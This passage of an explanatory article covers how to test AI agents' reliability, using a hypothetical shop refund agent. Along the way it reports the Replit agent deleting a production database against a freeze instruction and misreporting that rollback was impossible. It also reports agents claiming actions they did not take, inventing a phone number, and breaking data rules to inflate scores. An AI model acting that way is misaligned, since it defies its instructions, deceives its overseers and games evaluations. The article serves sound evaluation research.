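# Testing whether an AI agent's judgement is reliable: repeated trials, unfamiliar cases and independent evaluators

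## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent's judgement?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. A language model on its own only produces text, but with the right software it can look up an order, send an email, edit a file or move money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and carry out office work, and each company has to decide how far to rely on an agent's decisions without a person checking them first. They usually decide by testing the agent, which means giving it a number of situations, recording what it does and comparing that with what it should have done. An agent can do well on a test for several reasons, and only some of them will still hold when it is used later.

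### What a test consists of

An agent's model runs inside software called the harness, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when the work stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. A company that switches to a newer model or rewrites the harness's instructions therefore has a new agent, and the old test results may not apply to it.

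A case is one situation that the tester gives the agent, including its instruction, context and tools. A run is one attempt by the agent at one case. Anthropic calls these a "task" and a "trial". Repeated runs use the same case and settings, but their results can differ because a language model's output varies. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and an outcome, the state of things when the agent stopped. The transcript may not match the outcome, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

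The example throughout is a hypothetical AI agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a week for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the shop's policy, and then approves the refund, declines it, asks the customer for a missing fact or passes the request to a member of staff. Most requests are easy, such as one for an unworn item from an order that is ten days old, when the policy allows thirty. Others are harder. For example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The order is 34 days old, and the policy allows thirty days for a change of mind but does not mention damage noticed late.

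### Capability, reliability and judgement

If the agent handles the kettle sensibly in a demonstration, it has shown that it is capable of getting such a case right. Reliability is a stronger claim, that the agent will get such cases right consistently under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

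The definition has to be made specific to each agent. For the refund agent, somebody has to spell out "as required" by writing down what counts as a wrong decision, including refusing a customer whom the shop owed money. The conditions are this shop's customers, policy and tools, with something like the usual mix of requests. The time interval might be a quarter, or however long the shop goes without changing the model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly call for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence that lapses once those conditions materially change. In their view, an average score on a benchmark (a shared set of test cases with fixed marking) measures only capability. They also list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the field's open problems. A shop can write its own definition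 for refunds, but the conditions are much harder to specify for an assistant that will attempt whatever a user types, so it is also harder to say what a reliability figure would describe.

A more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable. A limited agent that approves only the simplest refunds and hands everything else to staff may be very reliable at that narrow job, while a far more capable one may decide the kettle case differently on Monday and on Tuesday.

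Judgement means choosing whether to act, ask, decline or hand over to a person when no explicit rule settles the matter. Researchers have begun to write test cases whose correct answers are choices of this kind. *DiscernBench* (2026) labels the right response to each of a set of requests inside institutions as cooperate, refuse or escalate. The agent should cooperate with a valid request that follows procedure, refuse one that looks cooperative but carries hidden harm, and escalate one that tries to get round a required approval. When a request breaks the institution's rules, the agent should refuse if it has the authority to reject the request, and escalate if the matter needs someone higher up. Marking a decision therefore requires knowing the agent's role as well as the request. For example, two refund agents facing the same suspicious claim should act differently if only one of them has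 authority to decline it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. An agent that lacks a necessary fact gets credit if it asks for the fact before taking any consequential action, or if it lists the possibilities and lets the user choose. It gets no credit for guessing, silently picking a default, or acting first and adding a warning afterwards. If a customer has bought two jackets and writes "please refund the jacket", the refund agent should ask which one, even though a guess would be right half the time.

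An agent can be good at a task and still be poor at judging when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) compares agents' performance with complete information to their performance when a needed fact is missing and they must decide whether to ask. Pass rates fell from 75–89% to 4–24%. The benchmark withholds information on purpose, so the drop measures how badly agents handle missing information, but not how often information is missing in ordinary work. The score for asking combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking) with recall (the share of the necessary questions it asked), so an agent that asks about everything scores badly on precision. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on that score improved both its asking and its task completion, and the gains carried over to other domains. The weakness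 therefore looks more like a lack of training than a fixed limit.

### Right outcomes from poor decisions

A refund agent might pay out without checking who is asking. If the person happens to be the account holder, the money goes to the right place and the shop's records look the same as they would after a proper check, so a test that inspects only the outcome will pass the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in an airline's agent and notes that anyone who guessed a booking reference could exploit it. Anthropic's guide includes a sample refund test that would catch this mistake. It requires a processed refund in the records and a transcript that shows an identity check and a payment of no more than 100.

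Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common such successes are. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers under a written policy. For each run that τ-bench counted as a success, they checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 when those runs were counted as failures. Mistral-Large-3 had scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but it fell from 0.68 to 0.16 while Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 0.61 to 0.27.

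These numbers count a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden payment, so the share of GPT-5's successes that would have lost a shop money is probably below 27%. GPT-5 also marked the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had faulted and agreed with about 94–95% of its verdicts. That is good evidence that it raised few false alarms, but it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. Even with generous allowance for these problems, many runs remain that a shop would not want repeated, and an outcome check would have passed them all.

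A sound decision can also turn out badly or be scored as a failure. If an agent approves a well-documented claim that later turns out to be fraudulent, the decision was still sound given what the agent could know. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking case in the successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic regards this as the better solution, though an airline might not.

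Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they consider an agent reliable when it stops or escalates because it lacks support for a conclusion. This rule is hard to apply because, as they also say, the reasons an agent writes in a transcript may not reflect the process that produced its conclusion. A single transcript can therefore seldom prove that a correct decision came from good judgement, though it can show that the agent skipped a check.

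### Approval and delegation

An agent's poor judgement does less harm when a person checks each decision before it takes effect. For example, the refund agent might spend its first month only drafting decisions, with a member of staff reading and confirming each one. Delegation begins when the shop lets the agent's decisions take effect without anyone approving them first.

The difference is easy to put in figures. Let N be the number of decisions a week, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. The number of wrong decisions that reach customers each week is then

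N × e × (1 − c).

With 1,000 decisions a week and an error rate of 1%, the agent makes about ten wrong decisions a week. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of them lets one through. Under delegation, c is zero, so all ten go through, or roughly 500 a year, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. To get back to one wrong decision a week without the reviewer, the shop would need an agent that errs only once in a thousand decisions. This is why Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

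The formula also applies to a tired reviewer who confirms every draft without reading it. That reviewer's c is close to zero, so a shop that relies on them has already delegated, whatever its procedures say. Some of the ten errors will be small overpayments that nobody minds much. Others will be refusals to customers who had a good claim, which are easy to overlook because a customer who gives up doesn't complain.

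In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build business software companies, delegated far more to an AI agent than he meant to. He was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had a prototype within a few hours and wrote enthusiastically about it for days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Then the agent deleted his live production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data.

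Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty is less well supported, because it matches text the agent produced when Lemkin questioned it.

The agent's failure of judgement came before the deletion, when its queries were returning nothing and it didn't stop to ask why. The deletion itself was not a failure of judgement in the sense defined above, because the agent broke an explicit instruction that had already determined what it should do.

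SaaStr's published account attributes the incident mainly to the set-up. The agent had direct access to the live database while developing the software because, without SaaStr realising it, the same database was used for both development and live data. Lemkin's rule about approval existed only in the agent's instructions. Nothing in the software prevented a deletion without his approval, so in practice the agent's decisions were final. To address this, Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

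### Three doubts about a good test result

Barriers of that kind limit what a bad decision can destroy, but they don't improve the agent's decisions. They are also less useful for the refund agent, whose job is to pay out the shop's money. A cap on the size of refunds would contain the worst errors, but within the cap the shop still depends on the agent deciding well, and it needs evidence of that before it stops reviewing the decisions. A run of pleasing results is not enough evidence, since Lemkin had one too.

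Test results are better evidence when the test meets three requirements. The tester should run the same case many times, because a single success may be due to chance. The test should include cases the agent was not prepared for, because success on a practised example may come from familiarity with it. And people outside the team that prepared the agent should set the cases, search for failures and mark the results, because that team has an interest in the agent passing and cannot write tests for weaknesses it has not thought of. Meeting one requirement does little to meet the others. For example, a thousand successful runs of a practised example are little evidence of how the agent will handle an unfamiliar case.

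## What does one successful demonstration prove?

Suppose the team that built the refund agent shows the shop's owner how it handles the cracked kettle. The agent examines the photograph, finds that the policy is silent on damage noticed late, and passes the request to a member of staff with a short summary. The owner is impressed and concludes that the agent will handle awkward requests well. The conclusion holds only if all of the following are true:

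- The agent reached its decision soundly, without skipping a check or getting lucky.
- It would decide equally well if it ran the kettle case again.
- The team showed a typical attempt and not the best of several.
- The agent was no better prepared for the kettle than for the requests it will meet in use.
- Agents that handle the kettle well also tend to handle other awkward requests well.

The owner can look for skipped checks by reading the transcript. Watching one run gives very little evidence for anything else on the list.

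### The arithmetic of one success

An agent that gets the kettle right on only one run in twenty may happen to do so on the run its owner watches. By convention, statisticians rule out a success rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time, so one success in one run rules out only rates below 5%. That 5% is called the one-sided 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate. Variation between runs is a problem in practice. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that even the substantially more accurate ones remained inconsistent from run to run.

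The lower bound does not account for what the owner believed beforehand. Suppose the agent is either good, with a success rate of 99%, or poor, with a success rate of 60%. A success on a fresh case, one that nobody has prepared the agent for, is 0.99 ÷ 0.60 = 1.65 times as likely if the agent is good. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe how doctors can revise a diagnosis by combining this ratio with how probable the disease seemed before the test. If the owner initially thought good and poor were equally likely, one success raises the probability that the agent is good from 50% to 62%, and few owners would stop reviewing refunds because of an increase that small.

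Even this small gain disappears if the demonstration uses a practised example, meaning a case that appeared in the agent's training or that its team used while adjusting it. A poor agent can do very well on such a case. If a good agent succeeds 99% of the time and a poor one 98%, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, and the owner's confidence that the agent is good stays at about 50%.

### How an example becomes practised

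Most obviously, the model may have been trained on text or exercises that included the kettle case or something close to it, in which case the agent may be repeating a known answer. The owner usually can't check whether the training included such a case.

Teams also tune an agent to a particular case by changing its instructions, without any retraining. The refund team might find that its agent refuses a refund for the kettle because the order is 34 days old, and add an instruction to treat late reports of damage separately. On the next attempt the agent asks for a photograph that the customer has already sent, so the team adds another instruction. After eight rounds the agent decides the kettle case correctly every time. Each instruction may be sensible, and the agent may now be better with damaged goods in general. But the team kept adjusting the instructions until the agent got the kettle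 case right, so its success on that case is no longer evidence that it will get others right.

A system can succeed on practised cases with no judgement at all. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released a "harness" that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recordings of human players, to show how little a score on those games means. The foundation therefore never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

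That harness was a deliberate stunt, but an automated process for improving harnesses produced something similar unprompted. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines the result, a harness built for a small model on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. The harness contained a table of 47 objects and their likely locations, along with fixed procedures such as using the fridge to cool things. It never called the language model, so someone who watched it put away a mug would have learned nothing about the model's judgement.

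The Foundation also discounts agents prepared for this kind of game in general, because it wants to measure general intelligence. A shop doesn't need to be so strict, because it wants an agent that is well prepared for refunds. It only needs to know whether the agent can handle refunds that the team didn't use to prepare it.

Preparation does sometimes carry over to new cases. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports an experiment with a stream of practice puzzles and 100 held-out puzzles, which the agents did not see until the test. Both sets used the same library of 160 basic operations. With expert guidance, a model called GLM solved 98% of the practice puzzles and saved the programs and notes it wrote. A different model, Qwen, gained no measurable benefit from them on the held-out puzzles. Training Qwen itself raised the number of held-out puzzles it solved from 18 to between 47 and 52, although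 some of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. No one could have told from GLM's 98% alone that its programs and notes would not measurably help Qwen on new puzzles.

Before a presentation, a team will sensibly rehearse the demonstration to make sure that the order is in the database and the photograph opens. If the agent makes a mistake, the team will probably reword the customer's message or pick another case. The team then knows that the agent will succeed on the case the owner is about to see, even though nobody has changed the agent.

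A team may also keep changing the agent after a successful demonstration, and the revised agent may not be able to repeat that success. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build their own harnesses for the ARC games, play five development games with them, and revise all the code twice. Across 27 such attempts, strong performance did not ensure that later revisions would work on other games, or even preserve what the harness could already do.

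### Choosing which attempt to show

A recorded demonstration has a further problem, because the team can choose which recording to show. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers use pass@k to mean the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, averaged over cases. If an agent has a 20% success rate, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A team that makes ten attempts can therefore usually record a successful demonstration of an unreliable agent.

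The chosen video gives the owner almost no help in telling a 99% agent from a 60% one. Both agents are almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. If the owner instead knew that the team had tried ten fresh cases and that all ten had succeeded, the ratio would be about 150 to 1 in favour of the 99% agent. The video might look the same either way, so the owner needs to ask how many attempts the team made and what happened in the others.

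Teams can show only an agent's successes without meaning to deceive anyone. People who make a video naturally discard the takes that went wrong, and may regard a failure as a glitch that isn't worth showing. Developers have stronger reasons to be selective when they publish test results, but in both cases leaving out failures makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

### What a demonstration does establish

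One success proves that the agent can succeed. For the refund agent, it shows that the photograph reached the model, the order system returned the right record and the tool for passing a case to staff worked. If any of these had been broken, the agent would have failed however good its judgement was.

On a variant of one ARC game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the leading models when the benchmark appeared, scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built. The score compares the number of actions the agent needed with the number a strong human player needed, so 97.1% is close to strong human play. *ARC-AGI-3* rightly concludes from this result that the model could perceive the games and act in them through the existing interface. But the same model with the same harness scored 0.0% on another game. The researchers had built their harnesses around three other games,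 so both of these were unfamiliar, and the agent's success in one did not predict its result in the other.

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they announced the result, since app stores may soon have to deal with agents that submit spam in bulk. One success was enough to justify that warning, because a spammer can tolerate many failures.

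A shop that delegates refunds to an agent can't rely on one success, because it needs to know how the agent does on typical attempts. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a one-off success may be poor evidence of typical performance when the underlying success rate is low. Where possible, they recommend publishing pass@k for a large k, or the success rate per dollar spent, alongside the best result. Their record of the run also shows that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review process, a detail that a bare report of success could leave out.

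A lot of work may also remain after a good demonstration. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. This is an engineer's rule of thumb, but if it is roughly right, an agent that is ready to demonstrate is still far from the one error in a thousand that the shop would need.

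### When one failure is stronger evidence

The owner would have learned much more from watching the agent fail on a fresh case. A poor agent with a 60% success rate fails 40% of the time, and a good one with a 99% success rate fails 1% of the time. A failure is therefore 40 times as likely from the poor agent as from the good one, while a success is only 1.65 times as likely from the good agent as from the poor one. An owner who initially gave the agent a 50% chance of being good should lower that to about 2% after one failure.

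A failure is stronger evidence than a success only when the two success rates being compared add up to more than 100%. If the choice is between a 60% agent and a 20% agent, a success is stronger evidence, because the 60% agent is three times as likely to succeed, while the 20% agent is only twice as likely to fail. Failures are more informative for anyone thinking of delegating refunds, because they want a success rate close to 100% and worry about agents that succeed only most of the time.

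The owner should still find out why the agent failed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that agents can fail because of a website's CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests, which have little to do with the ability under test. A critic can also pick out a rare failure. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts, so a determined critic can probably find one. That failure would be unfair evidence about the agent's usual performance, but it could still be decisive if it were one the shop can never accept, such as sending a customer's money to a stranger.

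### Don't we trust people after a few examples?

A manager may watch a new employee handle three refunds and then let them work unsupervised. If three are enough for the employee, it seems unreasonable to require hundreds from an AI agent.

Research on doctors suggests that a few examples are weak evidence about people too. In the 1970s, researchers watched experienced doctors and students work through standardised patient cases, hoping to find a general skill of clinical reasoning. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) is the classic account of this work. Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that everyone used much the same method, forming a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathering facts to test them, but the experts had better hypotheses. Success on one problem poorly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to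 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.3, the score on one case accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores on the other.

Elstein called this content specificity, also known as case specificity. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, calls it the most reproducible result in the field and notes that doctors are inconsistent even across problems with the same diagnosis. The usual explanation is that performance depends heavily on what the doctor knows about the specific problem.

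A more recent study involves a decision very like delegation. To qualify as intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand, candidates examine two real patients and discuss each with a pair of examiners. A pass mark means the examiners would be comfortable leaving the candidate in charge of the unit with minimal supervision. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, analysed 592 of these cases and found a correlation of 0.30 between candidates' two scores. About a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences in candidates' overall proficiency, while 63% came from the cases, including how well each case suited the candidate.

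Medical examiners summarise this with the reliability coefficient of the scores, which is 1 when the scores reflect only real differences between candidates and 0 when they reflect only error. Examiners generally want at least 0.8 when much depends on the result. The two cases in use gave 0.42. One case would give 0.27, and reaching 0.8 would take eleven cases. Inconsistent marking can't explain much of the low reliability, since the two examiners' scores for the same case had a correlation of 0.91. But the examiners could revise their marks after talking to each other, so their independent agreement was probably lower.

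Other research suggests that the case may not be the right unit. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) studied 6,342 graduating medical students, who each answered about 35 written cases with one to four questions per case. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within the same case, and little came from differences between cases. A student could, for example, recognise an illness and then choose the wrong treatment for it. The researchers therefore recommend asking two or three questions per case. A single success is still weak evidence, because one right answer may not predict even the next answer about the same patient.

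Medical examinations therefore use many cases or questions. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019), in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, extend the point to almost all assessment and conclude that reproducible scores require considerable sampling. Elstein and Schwarz think expert reasoning is very likely to be right in most cases, but an examiner can't tell from one case which doctors are the experts.

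### What we know about people and not about agents

The manager's trust in the assistant is based on much more than three refunds. The intensive care candidates had passed a written examination and trained for years before they met their two patients. The assistant has no such qualifications, but the manager knows a great deal about what people are like. Most of that knowledge doesn't apply to an agent.

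People who can do something hard can usually do the easier things that lead up to it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) used surveys to study how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know". This reasoning is sensible for a pupil but less safe for an agent that can play one unfamiliar game almost as efficiently as a strong human and score nothing on the next.

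A manager also expects a competent human assistant to notice when a task is beyond them and ask for help. The HiL-Bench results showed that agents can be very bad at this. Rabanser and colleagues found that models often predict poorly whether they are likely to succeed, and that rewording an instruction could make a model perform worse. An assistant who understands the refund policy, by contrast, will rarely change a decision because a customer phrased the request differently.

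The effect of practice is also harder to judge in an agent than in a human assistant. An assistant who has gone over the kettle case several times has probably learned something about late reports of damage, and can explain it if the manager asks. The agent may have learned the same thing, or its harness may contain something like a lookup table with an entry for "kettle". The manager can't assume that the agent has learned the lesson, or rely on its stated reasons to find out.

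The manager can have an agent deal with the same kettle a hundred times without remembering any previous attempt, which the human assistant couldn't do. A shop that relies on one demonstration is therefore going without evidence it could easily have collected.

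## How much do identical runs of an agent differ?

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent the kettle case a hundred times, with the same message, photograph, policy and settings. The agent might pass the case to staff in 88 runs, approve the refund in 9 and refuse it in 3. A real customer with a cracked kettle gets only one of these results. Researchers have repeated runs often enough to show how large such differences are and how easily a few runs can mislead.

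### Why the same case gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

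Identical runs can differ even when the model is set to always choose the most probable token. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses.

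Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents both at temperature zero and at the temperatures that the models' makers suggest. Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the suggested temperatures. Temperature zero also cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Testing at temperature zero therefore doesn't eliminate the variation, and the results may not apply to an agent that will run at another temperature.

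Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. The provider of a model used over the internet may change the software behind the model's name or send requests to different machines. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the versions of their harnesses but could not control what the provider did, and they point out that no team using a hosted model can. Tools may respond at different speeds, and web pages may change between runs. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer, so the customer's later replies can differ even when two runs open with the same request.

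Small differences can grow over a long run because everything the agent has written becomes part of the input to its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the transcripts typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the suggested temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

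In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent had to change how Django, a library for building websites, handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

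Most early differences are probably harmless changes of wording. We can't tell from this pair whether the wording caused the failure, because later random differences may have contributed. But something similar could happen with refunds. In one run the agent might look at the photograph first and treat the case as damaged goods, while in another it might read about the thirty-day limit first and start drafting a refusal.

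### Scoring several runs of a case

The most common score, pass@1, is the average share of single runs that succeed. While pass@k requires only one success in k runs, the stricter pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds on a case with probability p, and its runs are independent, then for that case

pass^k = p^k.

The evaluator then averages over cases.

The right score depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version works will care about pass@5. The shop's customers get the first decision the agent makes, so the shop should care more about pass^k. But pass@k also matters to the shop when a fraudster can keep trying. If the agent approves a false claim in one run out of ten, someone who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting paid.

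An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate these scores from a limited number of runs. Suppose the agent gets the kettle case right in four runs out of five, and the shop wants to know the chance of three correct decisions in a row. The obvious calculation is (4/5)^3, or 0.51. A better method is to count the groups of three that the shop could pick from its five runs. There are ten such groups, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.40. In general, for c successes in n runs, the estimate is

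C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k runs from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The obvious calculation gives too high an estimate on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. For example, an agent that gets a case right half the time has a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row. If many evaluators each ran that case five times, their estimates would average 20% with the obvious calculation and 12.5% with the counting method. Statisticians call the counting method unbiased because its estimates average out to the true value. A single estimate from five runs can still be far from that value, and five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 at all because the counting method needs groups of eight.

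### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, each with a pass@1 of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on any given case. The second succeeds every time on nine cases in ten and fails every time on the tenth.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every case | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always right on nine cases, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

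If all the cases are equally common, both agents make about 100 wrong decisions in a week of 1,000 requests. The second agent is more consistent, but all its errors fall on the tenth case. If that case is damage noticed late, every customer with that problem gets the wrong answer, and asking again won't help.

Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless consider failures of this kind easier to manage. Once the shop knows that the agent mishandles late reports of damage, it can send them all to staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with the first agent, which could fail on any claim. That agent will also give different answers to customers with identical claims, which could damage the shop's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal action. But the second agent's advantage depends on the shop finding the bad case, and running the other nine a thousand times each won't reveal it.

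Real agents fall between these extremes. One of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five runs, it would solve about 16% of the tasks every time, fail about 47% every time and have mixed results on the other 37%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them all five times.

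A stronger agent, which ran the model Devstral-2 in a harness the researchers had built, had a pass@1 of 63.5% and mixed results on about 27% of tasks. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the same model had a pass@1 of only 35.4%, and five attempts raised its success rate by 24.9 percentage points, about twice the gain with the researchers' harness. How much an agent benefits from retrying therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

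### How far a benchmark score can move by chance

These results come from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems in which automated tests check the agent's fix. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the whole benchmark ten times. They say most researchers run it once and report the result.

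For each combination, the highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 points above the lowest. If a developer runs an old agent and a new one through the benchmark once each, and the score rises from 31% to 33%, the new agent may be no better. These ranges slightly exaggerate the usual problem because they compare the best of ten runs with the worst. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two scores for the same agent typically differ by about 1.7 points. But published improvements are often only 2 or 3 points.

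To find a small improvement reliably, a developer has to go through the benchmark several times with each agent and compare the averages. The approximate number of times is

16 × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation between scores and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With s at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Since each pass covers 500 tasks, 36 passes mean 18,000 runs per agent. Large improvements are much cheaper to detect, and a single pass may be enough to find one of 10 points.

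The total score moves by only a few points even when an agent has mixed results on more than a third of the tasks, because an unlucky failure on one task often cancels out a lucky success on another. A stable total is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't help the customer with the kettle if the agent happens to fail on that request.

The study covers only coding tasks and models with publicly available weights, which were not the strongest models of their time. Bjarnason and colleagues expect identical runs to differ more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to grow, but they didn't test this.

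### Hundreds of runs on one task

A company usually wants an agent for a particular job, and a score averaged over 500 tasks may not show how much results vary on that job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore studied a single task in depth. They gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and told them to improve it. Each agent could try up to 40 experiments. The researchers scored its final program on a million unseen flights.

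The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.7148. The study has 584 runs, of which 312 belong to its central experiment. For that experiment, the researchers combined three harnesses with two models to make six agents and ran each agent 52 times.

Nearly every run improved the program, but the runs were a poor guide to which agent was best. Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the six agents' average scores were within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation between runs of a single agent was 0.0107. When the researchers compared two agents that used the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Scoring explains almost none of the variation between runs, because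 rebuilding a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

Even a substantial upgrade was hard to detect from single runs. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference that was clear across about 150 runs of each model, and cost about fifteen times as much at list prices. But a team that ran each model only once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one score higher.

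The agent also broke the task's data rules in ten of the 312 runs, which nobody could tell from the average score alone. Five of its programs trained on labelled flights that the rules reserved for evaluation. In the other five, the prediction for one flight depended on which other flights were in the same batch. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment, and excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

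No agent saw the hidden flights, so the programs trained on extra data may really have been more accurate. But a team that chose a program by its score alone would probably have chosen one made by breaking the rules. Violations happened in only about 3% of runs, so a team that ran an agent three times would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing one. Repeated runs therefore help to find rare misconduct, provided that somebody checks for it.

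A few runs were enough, however, to select a better program. When the researchers rejected rule-breaking attempts and kept the best of three, the median score was 0.0081 higher than with one attempt. This works because a team can inspect a program before using it, so it would not help a refund agent whose decisions go straight to customers.

The last check used a million flights from 2007. The agents had chosen their improvements using flights from 2006, and the hidden flights were also from 2006. On the 2007 flights, the average gain over the original program fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the original, although none had on the 2006 flights. Hundreds of runs had given a very precise estimate of the gain in 2006, but they couldn't show how much of it would last. The researchers didn't investigate why the gain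 shrank.

These results all come from one task, and the effects may be much larger or smaller on others. The researchers also gave the agents each flight's actual departure time but described it as the scheduled time. The actual time reveals something about delays, so the scores don't measure how predictable delays are. Comparisons between agents are still fair because they all had the same data.

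### Consistency across fifteen models

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is closer to the refund agent's work, since one of its two benchmarks covers customer service. Its final version includes 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested them on airline customer service cases from τ-bench and on GAIA, 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

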